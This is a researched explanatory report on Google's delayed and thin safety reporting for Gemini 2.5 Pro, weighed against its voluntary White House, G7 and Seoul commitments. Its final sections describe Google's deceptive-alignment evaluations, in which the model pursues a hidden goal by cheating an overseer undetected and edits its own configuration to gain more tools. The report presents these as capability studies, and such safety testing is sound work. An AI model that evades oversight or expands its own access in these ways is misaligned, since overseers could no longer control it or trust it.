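# The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card delay and the dispute over Google's Seoul safety commitments

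## What is a model card, and what had Google promised to publish?

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about how soon and how fully Google reported on the safety of an AI model it had already opened to the public. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety test results. It published a short model card, the document in which it normally gives such results, 22 days later, on 16 April. On 28 April it added details of tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Researchers and journalists complained that spring that Google had broken voluntary promises to governments. On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They did so in an open letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's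 AI division, Google DeepMind. A Google spokesperson told TIME, which saw the letter before publication, that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

Critics who accuse Google of breaking a promise have cited three: commitments it made at the White House in July 2023, a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued that October, and the Seoul commitments. These promises are looser than either the accusation or the denial implies.

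### Model cards

A model card describes a model's uses, limits, evaluations and safety results. Some developers call theirs a system card, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) treats the two names as interchangeable.

The idea of a model card came largely from inside Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each machine-learning model with a record one or two pages long. Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google email addresses. The proposal drew on the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components, and its main concern was fairness. Commercial face-detection systems, for instance, had made more errors on darker-skinned women, and people learned of such errors only after the systems were in use. The main part of the card was therefore a set of test results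 broken down by age, sex, skin type and similar factors, and by combinations of them. The paper suggested nine headings, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, so a card could leave some things out. But they wanted the card to help people decide whether and how to use a model, and it can hardly do that unless it is published with the model.

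Model cards began to include safety results as models became more general. A smile detector does one task, but users can ask a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, including things its developer doesn't want it to do. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025), the company kept some of the original fields and added an assessment of risks, mitigations and safety considerations, as in the card for its image generator Imagen 3. Google compared the format to a nutrition label and included policy leaders who need to judge a model's safety among the intended readers. It also wrote that it publishes model cards for its most capable models. This statement described its practice and did not specify timing, but Google made it only the month before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card.

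Google's eventual *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) opens with a short publication plan. Model cards give essential information. Google publishes one longer technical report for each model family, after the family becomes "generally available", its label for a finished product as opposed to an "experimental" or "preview" version. It would also publish further reports on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, at "regular cadences", with one coming soon. Publishing the Gemini 2.5 card before the technical report was odd, because Google's February report had called its cards summaries of technical reports. Google gave no date for the technical report or the reports on dangerous capabilities.

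### The Frontier Safety Framework and UK AISI

Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities under a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company checks its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version on 17 May 2024. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025 and announced in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Version 3.0 replaced it in September 2025, and version 3.1 followed in April 2026, according to the version history in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

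Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) centers on critical capability levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Google DeepMind sets these levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability each would require. Version 2.0 has levels for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It also has two exploratory levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model reaches one of the cyber levels, "cyber uplift level 1", if it can help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut the attacker's overall costs by a factor of ten or more compared with 2024 technology.

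Google DeepMind also runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which are meant to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. Each has an alert threshold, a result suggesting that the model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The gap between the threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer, and its proper size depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the threshold. A model that crosses an alert threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but the company must then assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which internal councils review and approve. The plan may involve tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), filters against misuse, or a halt to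 deployment.

If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, the framework also bars "general availability" until the responsible company body has accepted a safety case. A safety case is an argument, which others can check, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind defines general availability as public deployment that is intended for production use and does not significantly restrict users or uses. The three public pledges do not use the term "general availability".

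Version 2.0 of the framework describes testing in detail but doesn't promise to publish the results. Under its disclosure section, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities, subject to confidentiality. It may also consider telling other outside organisations. Google could therefore have followed the framework without publishing any results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any duty to publish has to come from the pledges.

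Version 2.0 is also fairly noncommittal about external evaluators, whom Google DeepMind "may" use where their expertise would add something. The external tester most prominent in the dispute is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Feryal Clark, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Google DeepMind thanked the institute, among several other organisations, for its input on version 2.0, and Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. It saw those models by agreement, as Google's public pledges gave it no right to examine a model before release.

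### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, and the sixth is the most explicit promise to publish that Google has made in any of the three pledges. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Those reports should include:

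- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it is responsible to disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is suitable for
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to judge whether the model is fit for deployment

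Under the first commitment, the companies also agreed to describe their adversarial testing and safety procedures in the same reports. The term "model card" does not appear in the text, so a company could meet the pledge with a document of any name, and publishing a model card would not necessarily fulfill it.

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "within scope", meaning generative models that are overall more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier at the time. A company that wanted to avoid the commitments would probably start with this limit. It is not obvious whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a company releases its next model. If it means July 2023, a developer's flagship model two years later would be in scope almost automatically, but if it means the release date, only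 a model more powerful than everything already on the market would count.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to qualify on both readings. In Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" and called it Google's most intelligent. Leading on benchmarks is not quite the same as being more powerful overall, so Google could have disputed that the model qualified, though doing so would have contradicted its own marketing. Nolan and Kahn concluded that the model was "almost certainly" in scope. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, an early and much angrier piece, described the release without a system card as a breach of promises to the US government.

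The pledge had not lapsed by then either, at least on its own terms. The companies said they intended it to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and nothing in the text ends it when the president changes. But Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

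### The G7 code of conduct, October 2023

The G7 code dates from 30 October 2023, according to AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. It lists eleven actions that the G7 governments call on AI developers to take. The third, in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is to publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The suggested contents closely resemble the White House list: details of safety, security and societal evaluations, capacities and limitations, effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing. The code adds risks to human rights and calls on developers to keep the reports up to date.

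The code covers slightly more releases than the White House text, because a significant release of an advanced system counts even if a rival's model is better. But its wording is weaker. The governments describe it as "voluntary guidance" under which reports "should" appear. The listed contents are only examples of what a developer might include, so a company could easily defend leaving one out.

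The evidence that Google committed to the G7 code is also weaker than the evidence for its White House and Seoul pledges. Governments published the names of the companies that made those pledges, but the G7 text lists no signatories. Nolan and Kahn report that Google was among the companies that committed to comply with the code. They also quote Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who treats it as a promise by the leading laboratories to produce safety reports.

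The G7 governments agreed to develop monitoring tools with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The result is a questionnaire for developers, which the OECD describes as voluntary and estimates takes three to four hours to complete. One of its seven sections covers transparency reporting. A developer faces no penalty for reporting that it publishes nothing, or for not completing the questionnaire.

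### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the two-day AI Seoul Summit. TIME and the Fortune article *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) wrongly place the summit in February 2024. Nolan and Kahn had given the correct month in Fortune four months earlier, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* gives the date of the announcement.

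Sixteen companies initially signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, welcomed the agreement as a way to establish "important best practices on frontier AI safety among leading developers".

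The signatories agreed to pursue three outcomes: they would identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for developing and deploying those models safely, and make their approaches to safety appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments. The full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), divides these outcomes into eight numbered commitments. In the preamble, the companies also affirm several best practices, including that they will publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. That wording is almost identical to the heading of the 2023 White House reporting commitment. But the Seoul text omits the paragraph under that heading, which promised a report for each significant release and listed what the report would contain.

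The only obligation with a deadline in the Seoul text is that each company publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google met it early, having published version 1.0 of its framework four days before the Seoul summit began. It released version 2.0 a week before the French summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

Like the earlier pledges, the commitments are voluntary, and the signatories appointed nobody to enforce them. The campaign group PauseAI, which accuses Google of violating them, accepts in its background paper on the letter, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that no jurisdiction enforced them. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who was then leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge on the day it was announced but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied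 by other regulatory measures".

### Can a report be late without a deadline?

The pledges differ in what they ask a developer to publish, but they share a gap on timing.

| Pledge | Does it require a report on each major model? | Does it name the contents? | Does it set a time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Yes, for significant new public releases beyond the industry frontier | Yes, including safety evaluations and adversarial tests | No |
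| G7 code, October 2023 | It recommends one for every significant new release | Yes, as examples | No, though developers should keep reports up to date |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No; it contains a general promise to report publicly | Only in outline | Only for the safety framework, due by the summit in France |

Google's best defence of the 22-day delay is that the White House commitment set no deadline. Read literally, it only requires that a report exist, so a card published three weeks after the model complies. But a report published two years after the model would also comply, and by then most users would have moved on to another model. It is hard to believe that the White House or the companies intended that in 2023.

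The surrounding text also suggests that companies should publish at or near release. In the sixth commitment, the companies acknowledged that people should understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use, and people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March. The introduction to the White House document puts making test results public under the companies' duty to ensure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public". Google could fairly object that an introduction is weaker evidence than an operative clause. But the White House text and the G7 code both call for publishing the results of tests that a developer runs to decide whether a model is ready to release. A developer that has done those tests should therefore have much of what it needs for the report by release day.

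On that evidence, the delay breached the evident purpose of the White House pledge, but it is harder to show that it breached the wording. Google's position is weaker on the report's contents. The pledge explicitly names safety evaluations and adversarial-test results, and it qualifies only the disclosure of dangerous capabilities. A report that omitted those evaluations and results would therefore fall short of the pledge even if Google had published it on the first day.

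## What did Google release in March 2025, and did the label "experimental" excuse the missing card?

A Google executive said the model card was missing because the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. By this reasoning, the release was a trial, and the card would come with the finished product. How much this excuses the missing card depends on how many people were in the trial and whether Google was really waiting for a finished product.

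### Who could use the model, and when

Most of the dates below come from Google's change log for developers. Android Authority (2025) reported the extension to free users, and *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (Li, 2025) reported the new label in the app.

| Date in 2025 | Google's label | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | Opened the model to developers and to paying subscribers of the Gemini app |
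| 29 March | Experimental | Began extending it to everyone who used the Gemini app for free |
| 4 April | Preview | Let developers pay for much heavier use, and kept the free experimental version running |
| 6 May | Preview | Replaced the March preview with an updated model |
| 8 May | Preview | Changed the label in the Gemini app from "experimental" to "preview" |
| 5 June | Preview | Released another updated model |
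| 17 June | Generally available | Released the stable version |
| 26 June | None | Shut down the March experimental version |

The audience was fairly small at launch. Kavukcuoglu announced that the model was available to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, the paid tier of Google's chatbot app, and to developers through Google AI Studio, a website for trying the company's models. The subscription cost $19.99 a month in the US, according to 9to5Google. Developers paid nothing but could send only five requests a minute and 25 a day, as SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) reported.

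Google marketed this experimental version as the best model available, which helps to bring it within the scope of the White House pledge. Kavukcuoglu cited its first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer, and claimed that it led on GPQA and AIME 2025, which test science and mathematics. It also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that hundreds of subject specialists helped write. Google described this as the best result for any model working without tools.

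The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the LMArena lead at 40 Elo points in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*. Under the standard Elo formula, that means people would prefer Gemini to the runner-up about 56% of the time, a real but modest lead. Kavukcuoglu reported a score of 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, but didn't claim that it beat the competition.

On Saturday 29 March, four days after the launch, Google announced on X that it was rolling out the experimental model to all Gemini users, because "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people’s hands asap". TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. 9to5Google reported that the model was widely available on the Gemini website that weekend, with the phone apps to follow. Free users had tighter rate limits than subscribers and a much smaller context window (the amount of material the model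 can take in at once), according to Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*. Google included the expansion in its monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we announced in March*.

The move to "preview" on 4 April changed the price and the limits. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* cited developers' enthusiasm and offered them higher limits for a fee. SiliconANGLE gives the new maximum as 2,000 requests a minute with no daily cap. The programmer Willison (2025) found that this maximum applied to customers who had spent $1,000 in total, while newly paying customers got 150 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. He also noted that the same model was still available free under its old experimental name. Google was therefore offering one model under two labels, "preview" for paid access and "experimental" for free access.

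### Google's explanation

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini models, gave the company's fullest defence to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April. As TIME later summarised it, she said the model lacked a safety report because the release was experimental. The aim of an experimental rollout was to release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before its production launch. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish details of them in a model card at the production launch.

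A Google DeepMind spokesperson had made a similar statement to Fortune the day before, saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn).

Google had been releasing experimental models to developers since at least August 2024, according to its change log, so the category existed before Doshi cited it. In its developer documentation from about March 2025, Google wrote that these models were not for production use and that it released them to gather feedback, to get updates to developers quickly and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". It also said that it might replace one experimental model with another without notice and didn't guarantee that any would become a stable product. With the label, Google was warning businesses not to build anything important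 on a model it might soon withdraw.

The same documentation gives less support to Doshi's use of the word "limited", because it describes experimental models as "available for all users". A week before the TechCrunch interview, in Google's *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025), she called Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the best models we have in the industry right now", which is also hard to reconcile with a modest trial.

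### Would an early card have gone out of date?

Google's explanation is based on a sensible idea. Developers keep changing unfinished models, so a card that describes one version may be wrong about the next. An outdated card could even do harm if a reader assumed that a reassuring test result from March still applied to a model released in May.

Google did keep changing Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 6 May version was better at coding, and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the company had released it a couple of weeks early because developers liked the model so much. From then on, Google automatically sent requests for the March preview to the new version. A developer who had read a card for the March model would have been using a different model without changing any code. A month later Google announced another upgrade, which it said would become the stable version.

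But none of this explains why the card came 22 days after the release. The preview of 4 April was the March model under a new name, and the first update in the change log came on 6 May. The card Google published on 16 April therefore described the model that people had already been using for three weeks, and Google could have described it just as easily on 25 March. If the card needed more work, it was not because Google was waiting for the model to stop changing.

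An outdated card is also easy to update. On 9 May, three days after changing the model, Google published a revised card and noted in it that it might update cards from time to time, for example to add new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised". A dated card for each version would have avoided the risk of misleading anyone and told users more than no card at all.

The timing of the first card also contradicts the rule Doshi had given TechCrunch. She tied the card to the production launch, but Google published it two months before general availability, with "Preview" in its title. The model still carried the "experimental" label in the Gemini app that day. Google told Li that "these are just name changes" when it removed that label on 8 May.

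Even if the paid preview counted as the production launch, Google published the model card 12 days after the preview began. Google now writes in its documentation that a preview model "may be used for production", which gives some support to counting it. In March 2025, however, Google described experimental models in its documentation as "available in Preview" and explained that this meant they were not for production use.

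*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston wondered whether Google had finished its tests and decided to hold back the results until the model reached all Google users. But free users of the Gemini app had been getting the model since 29 March, so under that policy Google should have published the results by about then. No rule that Google stated or Bankston suggested fits what the company did.

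Doshi's rule would have been a poor one even if Google had followed it, because some experimental models never have a production launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro to the public on 5 February 2025, and Willison reported on 4 April that the company was retiring it entirely in favour of Gemini 2.5. Under Doshi's rule, Google could keep a model like that open to the public for two months and then withdraw it without ever having to publish a card.

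### Was the release limited?

Google did restrict the experimental version, limiting developers on the free tier to 25 requests a day and giving free users of the app less access than subscribers. These restrictions capped how much each person could do with the model but did very little to limit who could use it. For some of the risks a safety report covers, who has access matters most. For example, someone planning a cyberattack may get substantial help from 25 requests a day.

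Google began selling heavier use the day after Doshi spoke to TechCrunch, so the limits didn't last long for paying users. Mowshowitz had already written at launch that he knew about the experimental label "but this is a rather widespread release".

Hundreds of millions of users will try things that no test team would think of, and will find rare faults that a few hundred testers would miss. Willison also noted that Google reserved the right to use free developers' data to improve its products. A defender of Google might argue that a larger trial is therefore a better one, but this supports releasing the model widely and gives no reason to withhold the card. People who take part in an experiment arguably need a list of known faults more than people who buy a finished product.

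Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the parliamentarians' letter, made a harsher comparison in TIME, to a car manufacturer that releases a vehicle and invites the public to report when the brakes don't work. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A closer parallel would be a manufacturer that tested the brakes, put the car on sale and withheld the test results for three weeks. Withholding the results is less alarming than what Croft described, but the label "experimental" doesn't make it any easier to justify.

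### Is a public experiment a deployment?

In their open letter, published online as PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the parliamentarians wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations", and that a frontier system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google DeepMind to adopt a definition of deployment that covers any model the public can access.

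This claim is mostly right, though "every meaningful sense" overstates it. Software companies have long distinguished between public test versions and finished products, which helps businesses that need to know whether a product will still work next month. The distinction has much less to do with safety, since a model can give the same dangerous answer under either label. The March model ran under both labels at once.

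Google DeepMind's own terminology also supports the parliamentarians. Its Frontier Safety Framework treats general availability as one kind of public deployment, with extra conditions that would be pointless if only finished products counted as public deployments. On a natural reading, then, a company can deploy a model to the public before making it generally available, and this is a good description of what Google did in March.

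The definition of "deployment" matters mainly for the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to carry out safety tests "before deploying" a model. It matters less for the White House and G7 pledges, which apply to significant new releases. Google wrote in its change log that it "released" a "public experimental Gemini model" on 25 March, so by its own description this was a public release.

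There are also practical reasons to prefer the parliamentarians' definition. If duties begin only when a developer declares a model finished, the developer can put them off by keeping the label "experimental". The broader definition wouldn't extend these duties to every small public prototype, because the pledges cover only significant or frontier models, and even Google doesn't release many of those in a year.

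### What a limited release would have looked like

At its I/O developer conference in May 2025, Google announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google called Deep Think "experimental" too, but handled its release quite differently from the March release of 2.5 Pro. It planned to give the mode to "trusted testers" through its developer service and get their feedback before making it widely available. Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to seek further advice from safety experts.

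This matches Doshi's description of an experimental rollout much better than the March release does. Google would choose the users, collect their feedback, and only then open the model to everyone else. In March, it opened the model first. Transformer pointed out that the March announcement did not contain the word "safety".

Google said it took extra care with Deep Think because the system was "defining the frontier". By Google's own marketing, the model it released in March was defining the frontier too, so the same reason applied to that model, even if Google could argue that Deep Think was more capable and needed more caution.

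Google had already used a restricted release before May. Its documentation from about March 2025 lists speech generation in Gemini 2.0 as a feature for "early access/allowlist" users, meaning people Google had approved individually. The company therefore had a way to run a small experiment when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A trusted-tester stage gives a company more time to prepare a safety report before public release. It doesn't guarantee a report, and Google didn't promise one when it announced such a stage for Deep Think. But if Google had spent the 22 days after 25 March testing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a chosen group, it could have published the card on the day the public got the model. The public would have lost about three weeks of use, at a time when Google was saying on X that the model was "taking off".

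## What did the successive model cards disclose, and what did critics find missing?

Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages. The model card of 16 April 2025 gave only five safety scores, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Google added results for those capabilities on 28 April and was still changing its numbers in June.

| Document | Date in 2025 | Days since release | Safety content |
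|---|---|---|---|
| First model card | 16 April | 22 | Five automated scores, all relative to an older Gemini model |
| Second version | 28 April | 34 | Added test results for dangerous capabilities in four areas |
| Third version | 9 May | 45 | Different scores for the March model, and new scores for the May model |
| Card for the finished model | Last updated 27 June | 94 | Refers readers to the technical report for details |
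| Technical report | June, no later than the 27th | 94 at most | New safety scores, results of simulated attacks, fuller capability results, findings from external testers |

Google labelled many of its 9 May changes as updates, so the third version is also a fair guide to what the second contained. 9to5Google reported that the finished model of 17 June had "no changes" from the 5 June preview. The finished model's card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), refers readers to the Gemini Team's technical report for more detail.

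### The first card

The five scores came from automated tests that compared the new model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the company's content rules less often when answering text prompts (−3.6%), prompts in several languages (−2.1%) and prompts with images (−4.2%). It also reported that the tone of the model's refusals was 5.7% better and that the model was 12.6% better at following instructions while remaining safe.

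These figures are changes from the older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, not rates. Google called the changes "absolute", which presumably means that they are in percentage points. A score of −3.6% on text prompts could mean that the rate of rule-breaking fell from 5% with the older model to 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from 40% to 36.4%. Readers couldn't tell which, because Google didn't publish the older model's rate. They could work out only that it was at least 3.6%, since a rate can't fall below zero.

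Google also left out the number of prompts, so readers can't judge whether a two-point change is more than noise. It didn't report how serious the violations were or list the rules. By 9 May it had added a list, which covers child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

The choice of baseline is also a problem. Gemini 2.0 came between the two models, but the first card has no safety comparison with it. Readers couldn't easily make one themselves, because Google DeepMind's list of cards, *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google never took past the experimental stage.

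Figures in the technical report suggest that the choice of baseline can greatly affect how safe a model appears. Google compared two generations of its smaller Flash models with 1.5 Flash. On English text, 2.0 Flash's violation rate was 12.7 points lower than 1.5 Flash's, but 2.5 Flash's was only 8.2 points lower. By this measure, 2.5 Flash was safer than 1.5 Flash but less safe than 2.0 Flash. Google said that the 2.0 models had refused too many harmless requests and that it had trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer. That may well be a good trade, but a comparison with 1.5 alone doesn't show it.

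Google disclosed far more about performance. The same card lists the model's actual scores on 12 benchmarks alongside those of five competing models.

In the rest of the safety section, Google listed human red teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, but gave no results. It wrote that staff outside the development team had found low violation rates in separate "assurance" tests, but did not give the rates. The only main safety limitations it named were that the model refused some harmless requests and that its tone could still seem "preachy". Twelve days later, Google disclosed that the model had crossed a warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

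This card did not contain everything the White House pledge asks for. It covered some safety evaluations and limitations, but it had no results from adversarial or dangerous-capability tests and nothing on bias.

### The experts' criticism

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the card at length on X. Kahn and Nolan quote him calling it "meager documentation" and evidence of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He objected in particular that it left out the results of red teaming, such as attempts to get instructions for a bioweapon out of the model. He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its tests and still hadn't finished them three weeks later.

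Bankston also disliked Google's plan to publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Companies often train a model further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, and the resulting version can behave very differently from the original. He feared Google might stop publishing separate results for such versions.

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told TechCrunch that the card contained so little, and came so late, that nobody could verify whether Google was keeping its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also criticised the card to TechCrunch. IAPS noted Wildeford's contribution to the article in *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, and Gülen (2025) summarised both men's criticism in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*.

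Woodside said that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. By his account, the public had gone about ten months without new results while Google kept releasing models. Google had also not yet published a report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model it had announced the week before. A spokesperson said that report was "coming soon", and Woodside hoped this meant Google would report more often, including on models it had not yet deployed.

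A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and pointed to the forthcoming technical report. According to Gülen, Google also repeated that it tests its models before releasing them. However, the critics were mainly complaining about Google's reporting rather than its testing.

One of the experts' complaints seems to be literally wrong. According to Gülen, they said the card didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. But a copy dated 16 April, kept by a third-party website, includes "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" in a list of evaluation types and links to the framework. The copy doesn't show whether the experts missed the line or Google added it within a day or two without changing the date on the cover. The line contains no result, so the experts were still right about what mattered.

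Journalists also disagreed about the card's length, with Kahn and Nolan counting six pages and TIME counting eight. The stored copy has eight pages including the cover, seven of them numbered. A reader could count six by leaving out the cover and the last page, which holds only the end of a sentence and a short list.

### Weapons, AI research and deception

The results Google added on 28 April cover the four areas in its framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical capability levels. It had crossed one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks.

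A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it can significantly assist someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Google tested for this partly with multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions from three outside benchmarks. It ran each benchmark 100 times with the answers shuffled, and the new model scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all three.

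Google noted that the knowledge tested by such questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that scores low therefore probably can't help much with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it can. As Gemini's scores rise, these questions become less useful for ruling out danger.

Google also had experts ask open-ended questions about individual steps in making or using a weapon. The model's answers were often more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, and some were "potentially actionable". But the answers did not "consistently or completely" help the user past the key bottlenecks. Google added that Gemini 2.0 would already have given much of the same information.

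The verdict depends heavily on the phrase "consistently or completely", because a model that sometimes got a person past one bottleneck would still pass. The evidence is thinnest on chemical weapons, because Google asked no open-ended questions about them in its own tests and left that subject to external testers.

Google tested for two critical levels in machine-learning research. One was the ability to fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost, and the other was the ability to speed up AI progress substantially, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that each take a skilled person several hours, but left out two tasks because they needed internet access.

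RE-Bench scores measure how far a model gets from a poor starting solution towards a good human-written one. If the starting solution scores *s*, the human reference scores *r* and the model scores *y*, the result is:

(*y* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*)

On METR's RE-Bench, a model that makes no progress scores 0, and one that equals the reference solution scores 1. The 9 May card gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 0.73, but elsewhere put its average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, which is hard to reconcile with 0.73. Google had recalculated the 0.73 using METR's method, and the 10–30% is probably an older figure left in the text.

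Under METR's method, the model gets 32 hours in total, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and in most tasks only the best run counts. In June, the technical report put the model's best runs at between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, and the model beat the humans in two tasks. This didn't trigger an alert because Google had set the threshold above human performance. Google explained that these tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so AI systems should find them unusually easy. That is a sensible reason, but Google gave it only in June. The 9 May card had simply described the model as "still far from matching human performance".

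Google's answer on speeding up AI research is also less certain than its summary table implies. The table reads "CCL (critical capability level) not reached", but the answer in the text is "Likely no". Google admitted that it had no dedicated test for this level. It inferred the answer from the RE-Bench results.

The deceptive alignment tests measured whether the model could undermine human control, not whether it was inclined to. In the stealth tests, Google gave the model a devious goal and checked whether the model could achieve it without raising suspicion. In one, the model worked in customer support and could close more tickets by cheating if an overseer didn't catch it. The situational-awareness tests checked whether the model could understand and change its own environment, for example by editing a configuration file to give itself more tools.

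Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven on situational awareness. It failed all 50 attempts on eight of those eleven. It did best at giving itself more tools, which it managed 46% of the time. On two stealth challenges it succeeded about 45% and 35% of the time, which Google described as similar to human performance. Google judged that the model would need to be competent at both stealth and situational awareness to reach the critical level, and its weak situational awareness left it well short of that level.

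### The cyber alert

Google has two critical levels for cyberattacks. A model reaches Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it drastically cuts the cost of a complete attack on a poorly defended organisation, for example by automating it. It reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it allows a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks, such as those on well-defended organisations or critical infrastructure.

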